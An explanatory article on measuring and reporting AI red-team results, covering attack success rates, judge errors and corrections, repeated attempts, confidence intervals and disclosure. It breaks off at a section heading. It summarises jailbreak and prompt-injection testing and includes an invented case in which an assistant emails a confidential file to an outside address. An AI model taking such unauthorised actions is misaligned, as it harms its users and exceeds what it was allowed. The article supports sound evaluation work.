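# Reporting and visualising AI red-team results for developers, regulators and the public

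## What a red-team exercise produces and who uses it

Red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave in unwanted ways. A team of people, or another AI model working for them, writes inputs that might draw out harmful behaviour and records the responses. The term comes from the US military, which used "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). In computer security, a red team thinks through a system's weak points as an adversary would.

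Red teamers change their prompts as they learn what works, whereas a benchmark, the other common kind of safety test, gives every model the same list of prompts. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes this adaptability as a main advantage of red teaming and as the reason the results of two exercises are hard to compare.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI runs an exercise with outside experts. The company first chooses testers based on what it does not yet know about the system and which threat models matter. A threat model describes who attacks, with what access and resources, and to what end. Next, the company picks a version to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the results may be out of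 date by launch, whereas testing the finished product shows what users will encounter only once they are already using it. The testers then get an interface, instructions and a format for their notes. Each case of unwanted behaviour they document is called a finding, and typically includes the prompt and output, the category of harm, a risk level, and how the tester arrived at that level.

Other exercises look quite different. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six of them, along with 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming is or who should do it. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two of the developers' exercises lasted six or seven months.

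Red-team exercises still vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and finds that the instructions alone differ along thirteen dimensions, including length, whether they give examples and whether they define the harm. To test whether these differences matter, the researchers rewrote five real instruction sheets into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which used it against five target models. With worked examples in the sheet, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% without them. Other features of the sheets may explain part of that gap, since the researchers did not add or remove examples independently. The evidence is stronger for the harm named in the instructions, because they varied it on purpose. A typical change of harm moved the odds of success by a factor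 of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. They conclude that a success rate published without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That seems right for comparing two exercises, but it is too strong as a general claim, because the rate can still show that something went wrong.

### Examples and rates

A red-team exercise can produce a kind of "existence proof" or a measurement, and much of the trouble with reporting comes from treating one as the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction.

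An existence proof needs only one example. When testers probed the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and a single recording was enough to establish that it could. The strength of such evidence depends on whether the example is genuine and whether someone can reproduce it, not on how many other conversations passed without the behaviour. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, assuming that the procedure would reliably expose a system that has the capability. With one false alarm in twenty, the odds rise twentyfold.

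A measurement is a claim about how common something is. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of goals that testers achieved under a stated number of attempts per goal. A goal is one specific unwanted behaviour the testers try to produce, an attempt is one try at one goal, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Definitions of the rate vary. Ofcom defines it as a share of prompts, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, published rates generally count goals. Testers who try each goal several times may report success within k attempts, the share of goals they achieved at least once in k tries, which rises with k.

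A reader who treats such a rate as a fact about the system, rather than about one round of testing, has to accept three assumptions listed by Chouldechova and colleagues: the tested goals represent a wider population of goals, the success criterion captures the harm, and the test conditions match those of the attacker of interest. Precise measurement does not make up for a bad criterion. In their example, a team that defines unwanted behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" could measure it perfectly and learn nothing about safety. Kaur makes the related point that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as the model, so it can change even when the model does not.

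The attack success rate also does not measure likelihood, which is how probable a harm is in a stated period or number of uses. A 14% rate does not mean that 14% of conversations go wrong, because testers, unlike most users, are trying to cause trouble.

Developers turn red-team examples into measurements. After open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps, OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used an automated classifier to check whether the system refused or safely reworded each request. Ahmad and colleagues value this kind of test because staff can rerun it cheaply on every new version. It tracks known weaknesses well, but a low failure rate is weaker evidence about weaknesses no tester has found.

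### An invented campaign

The worked figures from here on come from an invented campaign. Testers examine an assistant that can access its user's email and files. They pursue 200 goals, 40 in each of five categories, and the judge marks 28 as successes.

| Category | Goals | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Help with fraud | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Privacy leaks | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
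| Unauthorised actions | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Dangerous technical advice | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| All categories | 200 | 28 | 14% |

The single unauthorised action is the most serious finding. While summarising a user's inbox, the assistant emailed a confidential file to an address outside the company.

The campaign's coverage means which harms, attack types, languages, tools and system versions the testers tried, and how thoroughly they tried them. The five categories are one part of that coverage.

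### From transcript to headline

The emailed-file incident is first recorded as a transcript, which shows what the user asked for, what the assistant had read before it acted, which tool it used and whether it mentioned the email afterwards. Commercial tools now do much of the sorting that follows. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes its authors' own platform, which turns such a transcript into a finding with a score, a severity grade, the decisive prompt and response, and a link back to the whole conversation. The link is the most valuable part because every later step discards information that only the transcript holds.

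The judge reduces each transcript to a yes or no, which loses detail. In the experiment on instructions by Feffer, Qian and colleagues, a model scored each response out of ten and the researchers counted six or more as a success, so a borderline answer and a complete one were recorded the same way. A "no" can also hide differences. Ofcom reports that ActiveFence, a safety company, grades responses on a five-point scale that separates a refusal from a failure to recognise the prompt and from nonsense. If all three were recorded as "safe", a reader would miss that a more capable version of the model might understand the request and comply. Judges also make mistakes, and sometimes they have no rule to apply. At OpenAI, staff who review a campaign may find that no existing policy covers an example and must then decide whether to write one.

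The emailed file counts as one success in 200, or half a percentage point of the success rate. If the developer fixes only that fault, the rate falls from 14% to 13.5%. If the developer instead prevents half of the hateful outputs, the rate falls to 10.5%, so the second repair looks seven times as good when judged by the rate alone.

Real documents also lose detail at this step. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the count of four refers to prompts. Users receive responses, and readers can't work out from the card what share of those were harmful. According to the card, about half the samples failed in one of the four cases. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers found only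 one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

A severity grade, which measures how bad the harm would be, restores some of the information lost in the rate. The emailed file would probably earn the top grade, "critical" on many scales. But the grade alone doesn't show that the file was confidential, that nobody can recall it, or that no person approved the action. On the platform described above, the grade depends on how fully the system complied and on the category of the goal, so an email to a colleague and one to a stranger could get the same grade. OpenAI asks testers to note how they chose a risk level, which is an easy remedy if the note is reported with the grade.

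In a plain bar chart of the table, hateful content has by far the tallest bar, and the bar for unauthorised actions is one-fourteenth as tall. The severity grade is again missing unless the designer adds it. Dangerous technical advice has no bar, which a hurried reader could take as proof of safety, though 40 failed goals can support only a limited claim.

A result of 28 successes in 200 goals could be reported as "Assistant resists 86% of attacks" or "Assistant fails one safety test in seven". The 86% is a share of goals, not attacks, and neither headline mentions the file.

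### Who reads the results, and for what

Developers have to choose what to fix and whether to release. To choose what to fix, they need the transcript, because engineers cannot tell from a percentage what went wrong. Ofcom lists the possible responses: retraining the model, adding input or output filters, testing further, delaying or restricting a release, and cancelling it. One expert told the regulator that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, say more than 20 turns, since ordinary users rarely go that far. This argument has some force for hateful content, but little for the emailed file if the threat model includes a patient attacker.

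Outsiders cannot easily tell how often red teaming changes a release. In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, all from 2023 or earlier. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but no developer withheld its model. Ofcom gives a later counterexample, in which OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

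Regulators decide whether a company has met its duties. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and services that host users' content to assess the risk of illegal material and of material harmful to children, and to take proportionate steps against those risks. This includes risks from generative AI features covered by the Act. A 14% rate alone does not show whether a company has done this. An official would also need to know which harms the testers covered, how they defined success and what level the company considered acceptable. Ofcom, the regulator, advises companies to set thresholds that mark a model as unsafe for a given harm. A threshold is more convincing if the company set it before seeing the results. In 2024 Ofcom had not decided whether to formally recommend red teaming.

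Members of the public, and organisations buying on their behalf, decide whether to trust or use the system, usually with the least information. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that developers had shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases they studied; one released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Withholding examples can be reasonable, because a published attack may help other attackers. But Ofcom notes that when companies publish nothing, outsiders struggle to judge whether a product is safe to use or buy.

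Some recent proposals would let different audiences see different amounts of the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that outside evaluators give the developer their full private findings, while public disclosure may range from nothing to detailed reporting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would require a public statement of each evaluation's boundary, overall result and limitations. Even that statement might not be enough for a company choosing the invented assistant for its payroll office. The company would learn more from one sentence about the emailed file than from the 14%, and might decide to buy the product with outgoing email switched off.

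## Counting successful attacks so that the rates can be compared

Suppose the payroll office is also considering a rival assistant whose developer reports an attack success rate of 9%. This does not necessarily make it safer than the assistant with a rate of 14%, because the two developers may have counted different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared when both estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and both measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). They give the analogy of a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not show that the new drug is better, and enrolling more patients would not help.

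### Attempts per goal

The simplest way to raise a success rate is to try each goal more often. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt has no effect on the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A goal with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 98% chance within 392.

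The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported that their attack method achieved 89% of its goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, while an older method achieved 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the procedure and found that the newer method drew 392 responses for each goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and that a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method got one response per goal. The 89% therefore estimates how often an attack succeeds at least once in 392 tries, and the 31% how often it succeeds on a single try, so the two rates don't show which method is better. The older method had also produced 500 candidate attacks for each goal, and testing 392 of those would have made a fairer comparison.

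The researchers also measured how often repetition succeeds without any attack method. They sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, and the judge marked at least one success for 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 purpose-built attack methods, the best scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, beating a single plain request is weak evidence that a new method is effective. These models are dated and current ones would give very different percentages, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose responses vary between tries.

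The number of attempts matters for current models too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results for Claude Opus 5 on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Comparing the 0.2% with the 20.0% would suggest a hundredfold difference between the models, but the difference within 15 attempts is tenfold.

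### Mistakes by the judge

Even when two developers allow the same number of attempts, their judges may disagree about what happened. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is a, then on average the judge will report

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

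Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. It still reports a rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different mistakes on them. Those figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. If a developer published only the judge's overall accuracy, readers could not tell that the judge's errors had caused the difference in scores.

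The same researchers cite a study in which something similar happened with real systems. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The study also found that its judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as compliance.

More recent work has found even larger disagreements. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) had two automated judges score the same set of responses. One judge marked 4.4% as successes and the other 0.3%, and they agreed on only 0.12%. *MultiBreak* (2026) checked two judges against human labels on responses from five models. The GPT-based judge raised far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, but matched the human labels less often overall, so a low false-alarm rate is not enough reason to choose a judge.

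*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested four safety judges against 6,642 human labels, reports the most pessimistic result. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. One judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Taking a vote among the judges did not fix the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes.

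That audit probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. The researchers had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to score. For the same reason, the audit provides little evidence about the harmful responses that judges miss. It does show that flagged responses need checking, since by the paper's counts people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or about 22%. The percentages printed beside those counts are swapped.

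Judges can also come close to human totals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human reviewers on 300 responses in ten languages. GPT-4o marked 150 as unsafe and the human reviewers marked 136. Similar totals can still hide mistakes that cancel out. The study's larger test also raises the question of how to count responses that are neither safe nor unsafe. In Swahili, GPT-4o marked 129 responses as unsafe, 88 as safe and 94 as invalid. The unsafe share is 41% if the denominator includes invalid responses and 59% if it excludes them. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the developer made.

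### Correcting for the judge

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can turn the formula round:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. To use it, testers compare the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of responses.

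Suppose the invented campaign made one attempt per goal, and hand labelling showed that its judge had a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The corrected success rate would then be (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 10.6%, instead of the reported 14%. That is roughly 21 of the 200 goals. Of the 28 successes in the table, about 19 would be real and 9 would be false alarms, and the judge would have missed about 2 other real successes.

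Correction might instead raise the rival's 9%. If its developer used a stricter judge, with a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.01, the corrected figure is about 11.6%. The rival would then be slightly worse than the assistant, although it looked better before correction.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. For the campaign's judge, the switch happens at a rate of one in three, so correction barely changes the 35% for hateful content but lowers the 12.5% for privacy leaks to about 9%. False positives matter more as real successes become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about content moderation. If a system's true rate is 0.2%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures would give a measured rate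 of about 1.2%, six times too high. Checking whether an email left the account leaves less room for this kind of error than rating a paragraph of prose.

The correction is only as accurate as the hand labels behind it. If labelling had put the false positive rate at 2% instead of 5%, the campaign's corrected rate would be 13.6%. At 8%, it would be 7.3%. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the judge in the confidence interval, the range they publish around the corrected rate. In one of their examples, with a much less accurate judge, narrowing that range to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled responses.

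The correction also fails when testers apply an average error rate to a small category. For dangerous technical advice, where the judge marked no successes in 40 goals, the formula gives about −6%. This could be luck, since a judge with a 5% false positive rate has a 13% chance of raising no false alarms in 40 failures. The judge may also make fewer mistakes in that category. The correction adjusts only the rate and doesn't identify which findings are real. Because the judge marked only 28 successes overall, people can read all of those transcripts and remove the false alarms, leaving only the missed successes to estimate.

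Missed successes are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to read those transcripts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored a commercial transaction assistant and caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of fault. On one batch of conversations it reported no faults at all. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is "uninformative about true prevalence". A judge that caught only one success in five would make the campaign's zero for dangerous advice similarly uninformative. If 4 of the 40 goals in that category had in fact succeeded, it would miss all four about 41% of the time. The campaign's own judge, which catches nine in ten, would almost never miss all four.

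Hand labelling costs money, so developers have a reason to measure a judge once and use the result for every system they test. Lee and colleagues show that this can work if the judge's decisions depend only on whether the response meets the criterion. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it can fail when they also depend on which system wrote the response. He used exam questions, where the right answers are known. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's true and false positive rates was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The correction divides by this gap, so a small error in it can have a large effect. In one comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler tested exam answers, not attacks, but the formula is the same, and the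 safety audits above give good reason to think that judges treat systems differently. Developers who compare two systems should measure the judge on both.

### From one attempt to ten

The campaign made one attempt per goal, but a real attacker may make many. The formula for k attempts cannot convert the 10.6% into a rate for ten attempts, because the formula applies to a single goal and 10.6% is an average over 200 goals.

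These examples assume that attempts are independent. If every goal has the same 10.6% chance, the formula gives a success rate of about 67% within ten attempts. If attacks always succeed on 10.6% of the goals and never on the rest, the rate after ten attempts is still 10.6%. If half the goals have a 21.2% chance and the other half have none, the rate is about 45%. All three systems would have the same single-attempt rate, so the campaign's data are not enough to distinguish them.

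Published results suggest that real systems usually fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the results of trying five kinds of hijacking 25 times each on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares these figures, and those for Claude Opus 5, with what the formula would predict if every goal had the same chance of success.

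| System | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Prediction from equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the models. In every row the reported figure is below the prediction, and the gap is widest where the attackers had many attempts. The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others, and attackers still fail at these after succeeding at the easy ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains mathematically why the average success rate over all goals grows more slowly than the formula predicts because of the hardest goals,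 even though each goal follows the formula. Attempts may also not be independent. An attacker who repeats a failed approach gains less than the formula predicts, and one who learns from each failure may gain more.

A ranking of systems can change with the number of attempts, because the chance of success varies between goals in different ways for different systems. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed the settings that control how a model samples its responses. The average chance of success per attempt stayed near 20% across most settings, but success within 49 attempts rose considerably because fewer goals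 had a practically zero chance.

Testers can estimate this growth without making thousands of attempts. Feng and colleagues try each goal a moderate number of times and fit a curve to the spread of success chances. Under their model, the share of goals that remain unachieved after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller when more goals have a success chance close to zero. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

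The Claude Opus 4.5 figures illustrate the rule. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of goals the attack had not achieved fell from 66.4% to 37%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. If the trend continued, the attack would achieve about 79% of goals within 1,000 attempts. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and Feng and colleagues warn that a fitted curve applies only to the goals, attack, system and judge that produced it.

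More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a system never misbehaves but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its responses, independently each time, the judge will flag 40% of the goals at least once within ten attempts and 92% within 50. With the same judge, in the version of the campaign where 10.6% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, the reported success rate within ten attempts would be about 46%. Some of the 83% reported by Chouldechova and colleagues could also be judge error, since a false positive rate of 3.5% would produce that figure with no harmful responses at all. This makes the 83% a poor guide to how often the model misbehaved, though it does not weaken their argument that repetition raises the reported rate.

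Real judges' false alarms are spread less evenly across goals. In *Escaping Alignment*, almost every success that one judge reported on the 20 hardest goals was false. The judge flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those goals, which is enough to give roughly half of the goals a false success within 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one case, the attack that relied most on repetition had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal before counting it as a success. Having a person confirm one of those responses would be more direct.

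### The choice of goals

An attack success rate can mislead even when the judge is accurate and each attack gets the same number of attempts, because some of the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attack methods. Models complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without any attack, and with more than 80% in a few categories. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would forbid.

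The political category was little better. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Several of the requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, and a model can answer "yes" without doing it.

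The invented campaign could have the same weakness. Suppose 10 of its 40 hateful content goals were harmless requests, such as explaining the history of a slur, and the assistant properly answered all of them. Without those goals, the category falls from 14 successes in 40 (35%) to 4 in 30 (13%), and the overall rate falls from 14% to 9.5%. The hateful content bar is no longer the tallest, even though the assistant has not changed.

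The campaign's table also does not show that the assistant is fourteen times as prone to hateful content as to unauthorised actions. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such claims to giving students a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Testers have no agreed way to make goals equally hard across categories. One alternative is to draw the goals from what users actually ask, so that the rates describe how the system behaves in ordinary use.

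The choice of attacks has a similar effect. Against the 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack that CAISI tried succeeded 11% of the time. Its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing. A leaderboard that runs the same attacks for years tends to reward developers for blocking those attacks, even if new ones would still work.

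### What a published rate needs beside it

Developers differ in how much they disclose about their tests. VentureBeat compared how four companies reported prompt injection tests in spring 2026, and the results can't be put in a single ranking. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four ways of using the model and gave some results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered one way and gave a single score. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported one benchmark with 97 tasks.

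A reader can make sense of a success rate if the developer publishes these facts with it:

- The goals: how many there were, where they came from, how they divide into categories and which attacks the testers used. A few examples let outsiders check that the goals are harmful.
- The attempts: how many the testers made at each goal, and whether one success was enough. Rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts are much more useful than any one of them. A rate per attempt needs a clear label. In a public competition that CAISI describes, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and the share of attempts that succeed in such an event depends partly on how long people persist with attacks that fail.
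- The judge: who or what it was, the rule it applied, how it treated invalid responses, and its true and false positive rates for each system in the comparison.
- The system: the exact version, with its settings, tools and standing instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its own app, where standing instructions include safety guidance, than when developers reached the model without them. Claude Opus 4.6, which attackers hijacked so often through a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat.
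- The safeguards: whether filters and other protections outside the model were on or off. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, they lowered success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The higher figure is about the model and the lower one about the product, so a buyer mostly needs the lower one and a developer needs both.

Testers should also record every response and every decision by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because missing detail often made it impossible to recalculate a rate.

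For the invented assistant, the result might read: "We made one attempt at each of 200 goals, with outgoing email enabled and the product's filters on. An automated judge marked 28 attempts (14%) as successful. After correcting for the judge's measured errors on this system, we estimate a true rate of about 10.6%. We did not test repeated attempts." The rival's developer would have to publish the same details before the payroll office could tell whether 9% was better.

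## Showing statistical uncertainty and what was not tested

Suppose the rival's developer had also tried 200 goals and counted successes the same way as the assistant's developer. The gap between 14% and 9% could still be luck, because a different set of 200 goals would have given each system a somewhat different rate. By a standard calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from 1 point in the assistant's favour to 11 points in the rival's.

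Readers rarely get a range like this. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviews 28 reported results, 21 of which were single numbers with no measure of variability. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### An interval around 14%

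A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For a success rate, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that fits reasonably well with the result. For 28 successes in 200 goals, those are the values of p for which

|0.14 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true rate. The interval runs from about 9.9% to 19.5%. If the testers repeated the campaign many times with new goals, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true rate.

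The usual textbook method computes the standard error from the observed 14% instead of from p. It gives a similar interval here, 9.2% to 18.8%, but works badly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with a known true rate. With 100 items, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained that rate only 92.5% of the time. When every item had the same outcome, the interval had zero width. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. Arawjo ran separate simulations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson for a single rate. Bowyer et al. and Arawjo both warn against the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, because its intervals are usually too narrow in small samples.

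Intervals for the campaign's categories are much wider than the one for the total:

| Category | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22.1% to 50.5% |
| Help with fraud | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| Privacy leaks | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| Unauthorised actions | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| Dangerous technical advice | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
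| All categories | 28 of 200 | 14% | 9.9% to 19.5% |

The true rate for unauthorised actions could be five times the reported 2.5%. Across all five categories, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true rate is about 23% if the intervals are independent. Using 99% intervals reduces this to about 5%.

The Wilson interval assumes that the goals are a random sample of the goals that matter and that their results are independent. Goals written by hand are rarely a random sample. The interval also assumes that the judge's decisions are correct. Applying the earlier correction for judge errors to both ends changes the interval to roughly 5.7% to 17.0%.

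Official guidance on error bars mostly concerns benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST announced a draft guide to analysing and reporting benchmark results, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing. Red teamers therefore have to borrow methods from benchmarks, and they need to check the assumption of independence more carefully because attackers learn from earlier attempts.

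### Zero successes in 40 goals

The campaign's testers failed at all 40 goals for dangerous technical advice. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 40 failures would be (1 − p)^40. This chance is 5% when p is 7.2%, so 7.2% is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were higher, testers would have failed at all 40 goals less than 5% of the time.

The "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer without a calculator by dividing 3 by the number of goals, which here is 3/40, or 7.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it slightly overstates the exact bound. The 8.8% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions, while a one-sided bound limits only how high the rate could be.

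Both bounds assume that the 40 goals are independent and represent the wider category, and that the judge missed no failures. If those conditions hold, it is fair to write "Testers found no failures in 40 goals, so the success rate is probably below about 7%", but not "The assistant does not give dangerous technical advice".

### Retesting after a fix

The developer changes the assistant and runs the same 200 goals again. This time 16 of them (8%) succeed. If the developer treats the two tests as separate samples, the fall of 6 points has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 12.1 points. That range includes zero, so the improvement could be due to chance.

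Because both tests used the same goals, the developer can compare them goal by goal. The change stopped 14 attacks that had succeeded, and 2 attacks that had failed now succeeded. The other 184 goals gave the same result both times. If the change had made no difference, each of the 16 goals that switched would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2:

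2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2^16 ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads in 16 tosses. A p-value of 0.004 is strong evidence that the new version does better on these goals.

Arawjo recommends a slightly less strict version of the test, which gives a p-value of about 0.002, and Bonett and Price's interval, which puts the improvement between 1.9 and 10.0 points. In Arawjo's simulations, this interval was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for paired results. The interval is more useful to readers than the p-value because it shows how large the improvement might be.

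The comparison is valid only if the developer reruns all 200 goals. Suppose that 56 of them each have a 50% chance of succeeding and the rest never succeed. The first test would produce about 28 successes. If the developer retested only those 28, about 14 would seem fixed even if the system had not changed. A full retest would show no overall improvement, since about 14 of the goals that failed the first time would now succeed.

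Even a full retest can't show that the assistant will resist new attacks. Engineers who have read the 28 transcripts may block those requests without fixing the underlying weakness. A report should make clear whether a rate describes the goals tested or the wider population of similar goals. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model for AI evaluations. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises this work, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population, where the intervals are wider because they account for which questions were chosen.

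Testing the new version on fresh goals addresses this, but comparing it with the old results loses the precision of the paired design. The developer would need about 430 goals in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 14% to 8%. Running both versions on the same fresh goals is better because it keeps the pairing. The developer could also set some goals aside before the repair and hide them from the engineers. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such sets, because developers eventually learn the contents of public ones.

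### Many runs of few scenarios

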